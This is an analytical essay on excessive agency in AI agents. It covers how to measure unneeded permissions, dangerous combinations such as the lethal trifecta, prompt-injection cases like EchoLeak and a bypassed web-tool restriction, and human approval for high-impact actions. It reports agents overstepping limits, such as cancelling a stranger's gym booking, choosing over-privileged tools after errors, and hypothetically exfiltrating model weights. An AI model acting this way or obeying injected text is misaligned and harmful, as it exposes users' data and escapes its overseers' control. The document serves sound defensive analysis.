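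The gym case is harder to classify. The agent's job was to use the booking system, so that function was not excessive, and it needed access to the user's bookings. That access also let it cancel other people's reservations, which the job did not require, so OWASP's definition of excessive permissions arguably applies. But the excess came from a mistake in the gym's software, and somebody inspecting the agent's setup would have seen a customer using his own booking account. Excessive autonomy fits better, because nobody approved the cancellation, but only if cancelling someone's place on a gym waitlist counts as a high-impact action.

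If an agent looks for ways around a limit, whether the limit holds depends first on what enforces it. An instruction in the model's input is weak, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. OWASP recommends enforcing limits in the downstream system, where they apply even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. This requires the downstream system to work correctly, and in the gym case that was the part that failed.

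Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a related idea from physical security, the work factor, which compares the effort of getting past a barrier with the resources of a potential attacker. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. That may be enough to stop a person typing each one at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in less than half a second. They caution that the work factor can't be calculated for many barriers, because an attacker defeats them by finding a programming error, and nobody can predict how long the search will take.

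That search takes much less effort with agents. Few gym members would test whether they could cancel a stranger's booking, so a missing check might do no harm for years. An agent may test it during an ordinary errand. Axios reports that in other incidents from the same summer, agents facing a barrier "kept searching for another way through". The Australian Signals Directorate advises online services to expect agents that find and exploit vulnerabilities at speed and scale.

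Limiting such an agent's authority still helps, because it cannot exploit flaws in systems it cannot reach. An agent that can connect only to a booking site might cancel a stranger's class, but it won't get into a hospital's records unless it also finds a flaw in whatever confines it. However, a list of permissions covers only what people meant to give the agent, while its actual abilities also depend on mistakes in other people's software and on how good the model is at finding them.

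The Five Eyes agencies recommend regular tests of an agent's ability to bypass safeguards. None of OWASP's three categories requires such a test. Suppose two agents use the same booking account, tools and approval settings but run on different models, and each is asked to book a place in a full class. One reports that the class is full, and the other removes a stranger from the list. An inspector who checked only tools, permissions and approval settings would rate them the same.

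## Measuring unneeded functions and permissions

To apply the first two of OWASP's categories, an inspector has to compare the set of things the developer has granted the agent (G) with the set its task needs (N). The excess is everything in G that is not in N, written G − N. For excessive functionality, the sets contain functions the model can call. For excessive permissions, they contain rights on the systems behind the tools. This comparison doesn't measure excessive autonomy, because an agent with no unneeded functions or permissions can still act without anybody checking.

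### A mail connector with six functions

Suppose a mail connector offers six functions: list, read, search, send, forward and delete. An assistant that summarises incoming mail needs only list and read. The other four functions (67%) are excess.

The developer can use the set of unneeded functions to decide what to remove, but the percentage is a poor measure of danger. Removing either search or send lowers it to three out of five (60%), although of the two, only send can get mail out of the account. The percentage also depends on how functions are grouped. If the developer merges send, forward and delete into one function called "manage", the percentage falls to two out of four (50%), although the assistant can do exactly what it could before.

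The count is most misleading when one of the functions is a shell. An assistant with list, read and shell functions has one unneeded function out of three (33%), so it appears half as excessive as the original connector, but the shell lets the model run any command its account allows.

The proportion of unneeded permissions also depends on how they are counted. OWASP gives the example of an agent that recommends products and needs only to read the "products" table of a database. Suppose the database has ten tables and the agent's login can read, insert, update and delete in all of them. Three of the four types of right are unneeded, but so are 39 of the 40 combinations of right and table.

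### Weighting the excess by harm

One remedy is to weight each unneeded action by the harm it could do. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, use four weights, based on whether an action can be undone and whom it affects. Applied to the mail connector, with deletion assumed to be permanent, their scale gives:

| Unneeded function | Type of action on the scale | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
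| Search | Reversible, affects only the user | 1 |
| Delete | Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 |
| Send | Irreversible, affects a third party | 27 |
| Forward | Irreversible, affects a third party | 27 |

The remaining weight, 3, is for reversible actions that affect a third party. The total is 64. Removing search lowers it to 63 and removing send lowers it to 37, a gap much closer to the real difference in danger. The weights are still a matter of judgment, and adding them ignores that search makes send more dangerous by finding something worth stealing.

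Sharma and colleagues apply the weights to individual calls, including their arguments (the values that the model passes to a function). In one of their test cases, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. The task requires a call that changes scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An instruction planted in the notice would have the agent use the same function to redirect payment 6 to an attacker's account. A check based only on function names would have to allow both calls or block both.

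They built 10,471 such tests from the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. They scored each defense by its leakage, the weighted share of the tested unneeded calls that it allowed. For comparison, they scored a list that allowed each task only the functions it needed, with any arguments. This list leaves an agent with no excessive functionality, but it still leaked 36% and would have let through 99 of 609 attacks. A list that also fixed the arguments leaked 0.2% and would have let through one attack, but writing it required knowing each task's solution in advance.

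There is no standard level at which to count unneeded functions and permissions. Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege has to apply to the tools an agent can see, each use of a tool, the arguments, the data returned to the model, and the authority an agent passes to a sub-agent. An agent could see only the tools it needs and still have too much privilege at the other four levels.

### Reading what the agent has

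G is the easier half to measure. An inspector can read the functions from the application's tool list, the scopes from its access tokens and the rights from the database's settings. Some of this takes work, but G has a definite answer at any given moment.

An agent can gain unneeded functions without its developer doing anything. Many agents connect to tools through servers that follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server exposes over 90 tools, and almost all applications that use the protocol enable new tools as soon as a server adds them. If an update adds a function that deletes repositories, the agent gets it without anybody's approval. Inspection results therefore need a date, and a rule based on inspections would need to require repeat inspections or ban automatic additions.

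A tool's name can also understate what its code does. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examines the source code of MCP plugins and finds that they use files, memory, the network and system resources, and that some start other programs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that an access token's scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a bank transfer, rather than the particular transfer the user asked for.

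### Two baselines in MITRE's catalogue

CWE-250, the MITRE entry that lists excessive agency as an alternate term, uses two different standards for which privileges are needed. It defines the weakness as performing an operation at a privilege level "higher than the minimum level required", but its note on AI agents describes designers who use components with more privileges than "the user intends".

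These baselines differ. A user might willingly give the mail assistant the send function in case it becomes useful, which meets the second baseline but not the first. MITRE adds that the term "excessive agency" "might apply to multiple weaknesses". Engineers can use the entry as a label when sorting reports, but a legal rule that cited it would still have to specify which baseline applies.

MITRE rates comparing a compiled program with its list of requested permissions as a highly cost-effective way to detect the weakness. It warns that monitoring a program's use of system resources is unlikely to reveal excessive access that depends on an application's own rules, such as when a blog lets a user delete an entry without checking for administrator rights. The unneeded mail functions mostly give access of this kind, because reading a message and sending one can both look like an ordinary network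 connection to the operating system.

### The Android precedent

Researchers have automated that comparison for phone apps. In 2011, an Android app had to declare which of the system's 134 permissions it requested before a user installed it. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) examined whether apps declared more permissions than they used.

The researchers first had to find out which permission each Android system function required, because the documentation gave this for only 78 functions. They modified Android to log its permission checks, ran automatically generated tests on 85% of the system's functions, and found 1,259 with checks. Their tool, Stowaway, then searched an app's compiled code for calls to these functions, worked out the largest set of permissions the app might need, and subtracted that set from the permissions the app declared.

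The researchers ran Stowaway on 940 apps. In a sample of 40 that they also checked by hand, it reported 42 unneeded permissions, of which three (7%) were false alarms. In the other 900, it flagged 323 apps (35.8%). Of the apps with unneeded permissions whose code Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% had just one. The researchers traced many of the unneeded permissions to confusion among developers, who copied wrong advice from message boards, forgot to remove permissions they had used for testing, or requested the camera permission when their app only opened the phone's camera app to take a picture.

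Two of the three false alarms involved apps that ran shell commands. Stowaway detected that the app started a command, but its permission map did not cover what the command would do. Shell commands therefore made this kind of measurement less reliable even for programs whose code did not change.

Stowaway derived N from the app's code rather than its purpose. By this standard, a torch app whose code uploads the user's contacts does need permission to read them. Stowaway could find permissions that the code never used, but not permissions that the code used and shouldn't have.

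### Why the method fails for agents

Most of the calls an ordinary app can make are in its code before anyone runs it, but an agent's code contains a loop that carries out whatever tool calls the model writes. Under Stowaway's method, every tool connected to the agent would therefore count as potentially needed, so N would equal G and the excess would always be zero, even for the mail assistant with all six functions.

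An inspector could watch the agent run instead, but this shows which functions and permissions it used, which may be more or fewer than it needed. A summariser that hasn't searched the mailbox all month may need to tomorrow if its user asks for a summary of everything about one project. That request would move search from the excess into N.

For open-ended work, N may be unknown until the agent is partway through. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to carry a change in a timeout setting from one file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test, needs the second file only once it reaches the boundary between the two files, and should lose that access when the step is finished. A fixed grant would either include the second file before the agent needs it or exclude it when the agent does need it.

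Even a fully specified task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined this using the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish which permissions authorise which operations. Xu calls a set of permissions, or grant, minimal if it is sufficient for the task and no other sufficient grant allows only some of the operations it allows. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and administration services, 30–33% of tasks had two or more minimal grants. For Google the figure was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates don't show how often working agents face the problem.

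In one of Xu's examples, either of two minimal grants is enough to read project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One allows 286 operations, of which 144 change something, and the other allows 565, of which 61 do. A developer could defend either as the least the task needs, the first because it allows fewer operations and the second because fewer of its operations can do damage. Official scales don't necessarily help a developer choose. Microsoft rates its permissions on four levels, and in another case both minimal grants were at the top level, although one reached 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and the other 11.

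### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

Several research groups have avoided the problem of determining N by building test cases in which they know it. These tests measure whether a model uses unneeded functions and permissions it already has, which is slightly different from measuring G − N.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios and tested eleven models on them. Each scenario had six tools, three ordinary and three with broader powers, and any one of them could complete the task. The ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection. A model failed if it used a tool with broader powers while it still had an ordinary one left to try. Six models failed in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, failed in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

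GPT-5.2 mostly turned to powerful tools after errors. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. No attacker was involved, and a lost connection is no reason to think a task requires administrator rights. A company that tested its agent only when everything was working would have missed most of these cases.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The researchers gave ten models a choice of skills (written instructions for a type of task) and tools for email, online shopping and file management. These were arranged on five privilege levels that the models could not see. The models failed in 35.5–52.7% of skill choices and 45.2–66.6% of tool choices. Most failures were over-privileged choices, and in the rest the model chose nothing usable.

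Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed fewer than 10% of the scenarios in the first test, but 40.3% of the skill choices and 56.8% of the tool choices in the second. This gap probably comes largely from differences between the tests. In *FORTIS*, the broader tools usually need fewer details from the model, which encourages it to choose them, and any choice outside the minimum set counts as over-privileged, even if it is harmless. A claim that agents take excessive permissions "half the time" is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

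Both groups also made sure each case had a clear answer. Yang and colleagues discarded scenarios where the difference in privilege was ambiguous, and Li and colleagues designed theirs so that only one skill was the minimum. Xu offered six models a mixture of minimal and larger grants from Microsoft's real tables. The models chose a minimal grant 99% of the time but the grant with the smallest reach only 74% of the time, a difference that a pass-or-fail test of least privilege would have missed.

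People don't fully agree on how powerful a tool is, either. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) labelled all 3,264 tools from the 544 scenarios as read, write or administer. An independent rater checked 150 of them and agreed with 82% of the labels. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater chose "administer" where the study had chosen "write", a distinction a regulator would probably care about.

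Showing the labels to the models still reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while adding irrelevant information in the same format did not. In the best case, combining labels with an instruction to prefer the least privilege raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half the tasks were still not completed that way, so removing the powerful tools protects much better where the job allows it.

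### Generating permissions for each task

If the functions and permissions an agent needs vary by task, a system can try to determine N for each task and set G to match. This introduces the opposite error, N − G, where the agent lacks something it needs.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the agent's plan for a request, computes the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers it, and asks the user to approve any new ones. It was tested on generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. When language models chose the scopes themselves, commercial models reached 70–83% optimality and open models 20–34%. The same computation showed that six real connectors had more permissions than necessary. However, because the plan comes from the agent, the method doesn't protect against a compromised plan. If a hostile email has caused the agent to plan to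 forward mail, the computed minimum includes permission to send it, and the user has to notice the problem.

Other systems base permissions on the user's request. In *Progent* (2025), a language model writes a set of permissions and revises it as results arrive. When Sharma and colleagues froze the first version, leakage rose from 10% to 16%. They also compared Progent with AC4A, which writes its permissions once per task. The two leaked almost the same amount (10% and 11%), but agents completed 88% of their tasks under Progent and 51% under AC4A, a difference that measuring only leakage would have missed.

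*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compares granting permissions by role with granting them by task. It uses 600 written tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the permissions it needs, out of a possible 15, and each permission has a severity weight from 1 to 3. Limiting agents to the permissions their department might need removed 27.9% of the total weight. Adding a small language model, trained to predict which permissions each task needs, raised this to 84.4%.

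However, 21% of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, about twice the maximum that Noyan had set in advance for real use. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. A system that refused everything would score 100% on that measure, so the 84.4% is meaningful only alongside the 21%.

Predicting which permissions a task needs is also hard for the agents' own models. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the file permissions for 120 command-line tasks before starting them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that in that study, even leading models could withhold access a task needed while granting access it didn't need.

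The strictest approach authorises exact operations, such as one payment of a stated amount to a named person. The system in *Beyond OAuth* derives these operations from the wording of the request. In five sets of tests, it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. Surapani and colleagues caution that requests can be ambiguous, and a manipulated one may ask for more than the user meant.

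When need is measured task by task, a developer can no longer justify the send function by describing the product as a correspondence manager, because the request "summarise today's mail" doesn't require sending mail, however the product is described. But the user's wording now matters as much as the developer's did, and a request to "deal with my inbox" could justify all six functions.

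## Permissions that are dangerous only in combination

An assistant that answers routine mail has to read messages and send replies. The task needs both functions, so neither is excessive, but together they let a stranger extract private mail from the account by emailing instructions to the assistant. Checking each permission against the task misses this danger because it comes from the combination.

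### Why the risks do not add up

Let R(X) be the risk from an agent that holds the set of permissions X. Two permissions P and Q are more dangerous together than apart if

R({P, Q}) > R({P}) + R({Q}).

Stealing data through prompt injection usually requires an agent that can read private data, read text that may contain an attacker's instructions, and send data out. If the agent lacks any one of these abilities, the attack usually fails.

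Some invented numbers show the effect. Let d be the chance that the agent can reach something worth stealing, u the chance that hostile text then reaches it and changes what it does, and s the chance that the data it tries to send gets out. The chance of a leak is the product:

L = d × u × s

If d = 0.9, u = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the risk L = d × u × s is 0.045, or 4.5%. An agent with only one of the three abilities has zeros for the other two, so its risk is zero. A filter that catches half of all hostile instructions halves u and reduces the risk to 2.25%. Removing every way to send data makes s zero, and therefore L too.

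*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the same condition into five parts: access to a secret, a trigger, authority to act, a permitted way to send data out, and an adversary who can receive the result. Removing any one of them prevents the leak but not other harm, since an agent that cannot send anything may still delete files or give its user a false summary.

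Combined risk can also be smaller than the sum of the individual risks. The send and forward permissions both let mail out of an account, so an assistant with both is hardly more dangerous than an assistant with one. Removing only the send permission therefore reduces the risk very little, although it lowered the mail connector's additive score from 64 to 37.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

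The dangerous set is usually called the "lethal trifecta", a name given by Simon Willison, the programmer who also coined the term "prompt injection". His *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) told users to avoid combining all three abilities in one agent. Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule for developers. Under this rule, an agent should have "no more than two" of three properties within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

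| | Willison's trifecta | Meta's rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Exposure to untrusted content | A: can process untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Access to private data | B: can have access to sensitive systems or private data |
| Effect | Can communicate externally in a way that could leak data | C: can change state or communicate externally |
| Main harm covered | Theft of data | Theft of data and other serious effects of injection |
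| If all three are present | Avoid the combination | Require supervision, such as human approval |

Willison defines the properties broadly. Untrusted content is any attacker-controlled text or image that could reach the model, so an ordinary inbox counts because anybody can write to it. An inbox also contains private data, so a mail assistant has two of the three properties as soon as it can read mail. A tool can provide the third, a way to send data out, by making a web request, loading an image or showing the user a link to click.

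He also explains that vendors can't solve the problem alone, because users now connect tools from many makers to one agent and no single maker controls the resulting combination of permissions. Vendors have fixed most reported leaks in their own products by blocking the route by which data got out. A single tool can also provide the whole dangerous combination. GitHub's official connector could read private repositories and public issues, which an attacker can file, and it could publish proposed code changes that exposed what it had read.

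Meta's rule has a forerunner in the Chrome browser team's Rule of 2, which tells programmers not to combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in the same piece of code. For agents, Meta gives an example of each permitted pair:

- A travel assistant (A and B) searches the web and knows the user's private details. A person confirms every booking or payment, and the assistant cannot open web addresses that it has composed itself.
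- A research assistant (A and C) browses freely and fills in forms, but works in an isolated browser without the user's logins.
- A coding agent (B and C) changes a company's production systems and reads only material from authors the company trusts.

The travel assistant still makes bookings, so its developer has restricted C without removing it. Someone has to judge when a property is restricted enough that it no longer counts. Meta also allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. It might start by browsing the internet (A and C), then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The order matters because hostile text from the web remains in the model's input after browsing ends.

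### The pair that Meta first called safe

Meta's original diagram labelled the overlap between any two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule for covering harm other than data theft, but objected to that label for the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state. He argued that this pair could do harm without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can post from a company's account could be made to publish abuse.

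Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes access to any sensitive system. An agent without B may change things, but only where the changes don't affect its user's security, such as in a sealed test environment. Under that reading, the company's public account is probably a sensitive system, so the posting agent has all three properties. Meta kept the rule and changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

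Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but B and C are then no longer independent, because any agent that can change something important has both. For such agents, the rule in effect requires supervision whenever they read untrusted text, so its effect depends on which systems count as sensitive. OWASP's term "high-impact" leaves a similar question open.

Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule therefore wouldn't have prevented the gym agent from cancelling a stranger's place, since no hostile text was involved.

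### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security privately reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a worker's email and files. An outsider could send the worker an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email while answering a question, it could leak confidential material to the outsider without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim Security published it under the name EchoLeak on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

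*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls the attack the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a working product, although Willison lists similar reports against other products from April 2023 onwards. Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak theft, but no attacker is known to have carried it out.

Copilot could not send email by itself, but data could still leave through a web request, which the application could trigger automatically as a side effect of how it displayed answers. An inspector who checked Copilot's list of tools for a send function would have concluded that the third property was missing. Microsoft had built several defenses against this kind of leak, and the researchers got past each of them.

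Sources classify EchoLeak differently. Reddy and Gujral label the step in which Copilot retrieves the outsider's email as excessive agency, saying it violates least privilege. But reading incoming mail was part of Copilot's job. Their label fits better if need is judged separately for each question, because an answer about an internal project may not require mail from outside. In OWASP's agentic list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead give EchoLeak as an example of agent goal hijack and put the GitHub case under supply chain vulnerabilities, although both failures have the same three ingredients.

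### When nothing is excessive

Every permission of the assistant that answers mail is necessary, and the assistant still has the whole trifecta.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a less familiar example. A company asks an agent to look up a newly published software flaw and check whether its model-training system uses the affected library. The agent may legitimately have access to the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it needs a web connection for the search. Together, these permissions would let it send the weights directly out of the company. A deceptive agent could do this even if no attacker was involved.

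Only excessive autonomy still applies in these cases, and only if the harmful step counts as high-impact. The agentic list comes closer to covering them. According to the summary in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, its entry on tool misuse includes "unsafe chaining" of legitimate tools. That describes the misuse but doesn't specify which sets of tools a developer should avoid.

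The word "necessary" can be stretched to cover combinations of permissions. If two agents could share the work, with one reading mail and the other sending replies, no single agent needs both permissions, so giving both to one agent is excessive even though the task requires each. An inspector who took this view would have to compare the agent with other designs the developer could have chosen, which is much harder than reading a list of permissions.

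For a regulator, a limit on combinations has a clear advantage over OWASP's first two categories because describing the agent's job more broadly does not remove any of the three properties. However, the limit works badly as a criterion for autonomy. An agent that runs a warehouse for a month using only trusted internal data passes because it has only properties B and C, while a modest mail assistant that replies to strangers needs supervision because it has all three.

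### The cost of checking

Twenty permissions can be combined into 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. GitHub's official server alone has over 90 tools, which form more than 117,000 triples. No reviewer can consider each combination separately.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking components separately cannot replace checking the whole. The proof needs only two capabilities that are harmless alone and a rule that having both produces a forbidden third. In the same model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so removing a permission never creates a danger. Real agents differ slightly, because an agent that loses the function for asking its user to confirm an action may become more dangerous.

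An unsafe set of permissions is minimal if removing any one of them makes it safe. Spera's claim that recognising a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) repeats, appears to be wrong. It would mean that no fast method is likely to exist, but Spera's own algorithm quickly computes everything a set of permissions can reach. A reviewer can therefore check a set of 20 by running the algorithm once on the whole set and then 20 more times, leaving out a different permission each time. Listing every minimal unsafe set is harder, because 20 permissions could have as many as 184,756 of them.

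Reviewers can avoid most of the work of checking combinations by labelling each permission with the properties it provides. Twenty permissions then need 20 labels, and a program checks whether the combined labels match a known dangerous pattern. The result depends on correct labels and on someone having already identified the pattern.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) scanned 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry of add-ons for agents. Their scanner searched each skill's instructions and code for eight capabilities, such as reading files or making network connections. It then looked for ten forbidden combinations, such as file reading together with outgoing connections. The scanner found no forbidden combination in 651 of the skills on their own. Those skills form 211,575 possible pairs, and it flagged 47,075 of these (22.25%) because the two skills together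 had a forbidden combination.

Most of the flags were false alarms, often because the scanner had matched words in a skill's documentation. Two language models and then a person reviewed 200 flagged cases, and after weighting, 18.2% showed a real risk (95% confidence interval 11.3–27.4%). With an extra assumption about pairs that match several patterns, this comes to about 4% of all pairs. If a user installed 20 of these skills at random, the scanner would flag about 42 of the 190 pairs, and roughly eight would be real risks. The estimate relies on one human reviewer, who saw the models' verdicts before judging the cases.

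Wang and colleagues also built a checker that examines the whole installed set whenever a user adds a skill. Each check takes less than a millisecond, which is fast enough to run at every installation. However, a checker that blocked installation based on these labels would mostly block harmless sets.

Their other experiment tested whether models use a dangerous combination once they have it. When asked directly to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. In a control, six models from other companies complied most often with no skills installed (17 of 18 responses) and less often with a dangerous pair installed (11 of 18).

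The pair of permissions therefore determined what an agent could do without making the models more willing to do it. Whether an agent acted depended on the model. The control used an explicit request, so it provides little evidence about prompt injection. In a separate batch of 27 trials with injected instructions, no model made a forbidden tool call, but that is too few trials to rule out occasional successful injections.

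### Combinations across agents and over time

Businesses have long dealt with dangerous combinations of permissions through separation of duties. For example, the employee who adds a supplier to the accounts does not also approve payments to that supplier. The business needs both permissions, and giving them to different people makes fraud harder.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend the same arrangement for agents, with separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" and strict controls on what passes between them. In a mail system, the reader would read messages from strangers and the actuator would send replies.

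Splitting the roles is not enough by itself. Two employees have to agree to commit a fraud, but if the reader copies a hostile instruction into its summary, the instruction can affect the actuator the same way. Spera's criterion reflects this by classing a group of agents as unsafe if their pooled capabilities include an unsafe set, however those capabilities are divided among them.

Separating the component that reads customers' messages from the one that acts on them helps if the reader can pass on too little for an attacker to combine the two components' capabilities. Suppose the reader can pass on only a date and one of five categories of request. An attacker might still make it choose the wrong category, but could not pass along an instruction to search for passwords. However, the acting component can send only standard replies, because it never sees what the customer wrote.

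Older research on computer security found similar problems. Wang and colleagues cite McCullough's 1988 result that two systems can each keep secret inputs from affecting public outputs, but fail to do so when connected. Researchers later looked for permission leaks between Android apps, where an app with access to some data passes it to an app without that access. One project covered 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs of apps.

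*Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) describes a phone agent that reads private information in one app and types it into another that had no permission to read it. Android's permission checks and the barriers between apps remain in place, but they don't cover what an agent sees on the screen and enters elsewhere.

Dangerous combinations can also form across sessions. Meta's rule applies within a session, which suits an agent that retains nothing between sessions, but many agents keep a memory. On Monday, an agent without access to private data might browse the web and save a note that contains a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the agent has access to private data but cannot browse, and it reads the note. Each session seems to have only two properties, but the attacker's text has reached an agent with access to private data. To prevent this, the developer has to treat the note as untrusted input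 on Tuesday as well.

Some agents have all three properties permanently. *ASTELD* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that OpenClaw, the agent in the gym case, combines them by design, and that an attacker who alters its memory files can keep influencing it after a restart. Memory also increases the possible damage because it collects facts from many earlier conversations in one place.

### Enforcing a limit

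The simplest way to enforce a limit is to refuse certain combinations of permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a system with a fixed filter that checks the permissions chosen for each task. If they would let an agent both read a database and send external email or make web requests, the filter removes the external permission. The filter doesn't use a model, so hostile text cannot override it. But the policy also blocks ordinary business tasks, such as looking up a customer's invoice and emailing it to the customer.

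Other designs allow both permissions but control what flows between them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) has the agent write its actions as code, and a compiler rejects code that would send classified data to an unauthorised place. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) puts the check between the agent and its tools, and treats everything the agent writes as untrusted. This design covers a chain of agents only if the platform can identify which agent is making each call, and it doesn't secure messages between agents.

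Companies have mostly restricted how data can leave the system. In June 2026, OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Hostile text can still distort an answer, but attackers have fewer ways to get data out. Willison approved of the design and inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect users against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief said that the mode reduces functionality somewhat and is meant for people at higher risk.

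Finding every route by which an attacker could extract data is difficult. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which should have stopped attackers from sending data out in a made-up address. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had bypassed this restriction. The tool also followed links on pages it had already opened, and Paul used them to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw.

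Anthropic has also worked on stopping injection itself. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an auto mode in which software screens the agent's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it with 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. An Anthropic employee wrote that Anthropic should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

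In the formula, auto mode makes u very small, whereas removing the way out makes s zero. Even if the 720 attempts were a random sample of what attackers try, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. Real attackers also adapt their attacks to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison had earlier reported on, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this against 12 published defenses. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most were originally published with attack success rates near zero.

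Auto mode is newer than those defenses and may well hold up better. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and suggested a case he thought it might miss. A software package could include instructions for the agent to run a second program that looks like a routine part of testing but secretly sends out data. Each step would resemble a coding agent's normal work. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if triggered in the wrong way.

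## Human approval for high-impact actions

When an agent needs every function and permission it has, the only one of OWASP's causes of excessive agency that can still apply is the third, in which a high-impact action goes ahead without independent verification or approval. A rule based on this test would have to define which actions are high-impact, who decides this, what the approver sees, how long the approver has to respond, and what record is kept.

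### Five questions and three sets of answers

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, argues that some decisions are too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. It recommends human approval for these decisions but leaves many of the details as open questions. OWASP and the Five Eyes cyber agencies have since answered some of them.

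| | OWASP (2025) | Shavit and colleagues (2023) | Australian Signals Directorate and partners (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which actions? | "High-impact" ones, such as deleting documents | Those too important to get wrong, such as a large irreversible payment | Those with high impact or a high cost of error, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and deletion of critical records |
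| Who decides? | Not stated | Left open between user and deployer | System designers or operators, not the agent |
| What does the approver see? | The drafted message, in the mailbox example | Enough context to understand the implications | Not specified |
| How long is the review? | Not specified | Asks about minimum review times | Not specified, but requests to delete logs wait until a human has reviewed them |
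| What record remains? | Logs of tool activity | A ledger of actions, ideally with the agent's reasoning | Comprehensive logs that the agent cannot write to |

The most important answer in the table is the agencies' position that designers and operators, rather than the model, should decide which actions need human approval. If the model decides when to ask, a hostile email that gets it to forward private mail can also get it to skip the approval request. However, designers and operators have an incentive to keep the list of high-impact actions short, because customers dislike interruptions.

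Shavit and colleagues warn that a user who has to approve many decisions must make each one quickly, and that approval can become a "rubber stamp". A minimum review time would keep each request on screen for longer, but would not ensure that anyone reads it. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that an agent could stop periodically until a person reauthorises it. This limits how long the agent runs unattended, regardless of what it does, so it is closer to a cap on autonomy than to approval of particular actions.

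None of the three explicitly calls for a record of what the approver saw. After an accident, an investigator who has only a log entry showing that somebody clicked "approve" at 14:02 can't tell whether the screen displayed the attachment or only its file name.

### Which actions are high-impact

The obvious criteria for defining a high-impact action are whether it is irreversible, involves money, has legal effect or affects third parties. Some ordinary actions, such as merging code (adding a change to the shared version of a program), are high-impact under some of these criteria but not others.

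| Criterion | Sending an email | Merging code | Paying an invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to undo | Yes | No, unless the merge sets off something else | Usually |
| Spends money | No | No | Yes |
| Has legal effect | Depends on the wording | Rarely | Yes, it settles a debt |
| Affects third parties | Yes | Depends on who runs the code | Yes |

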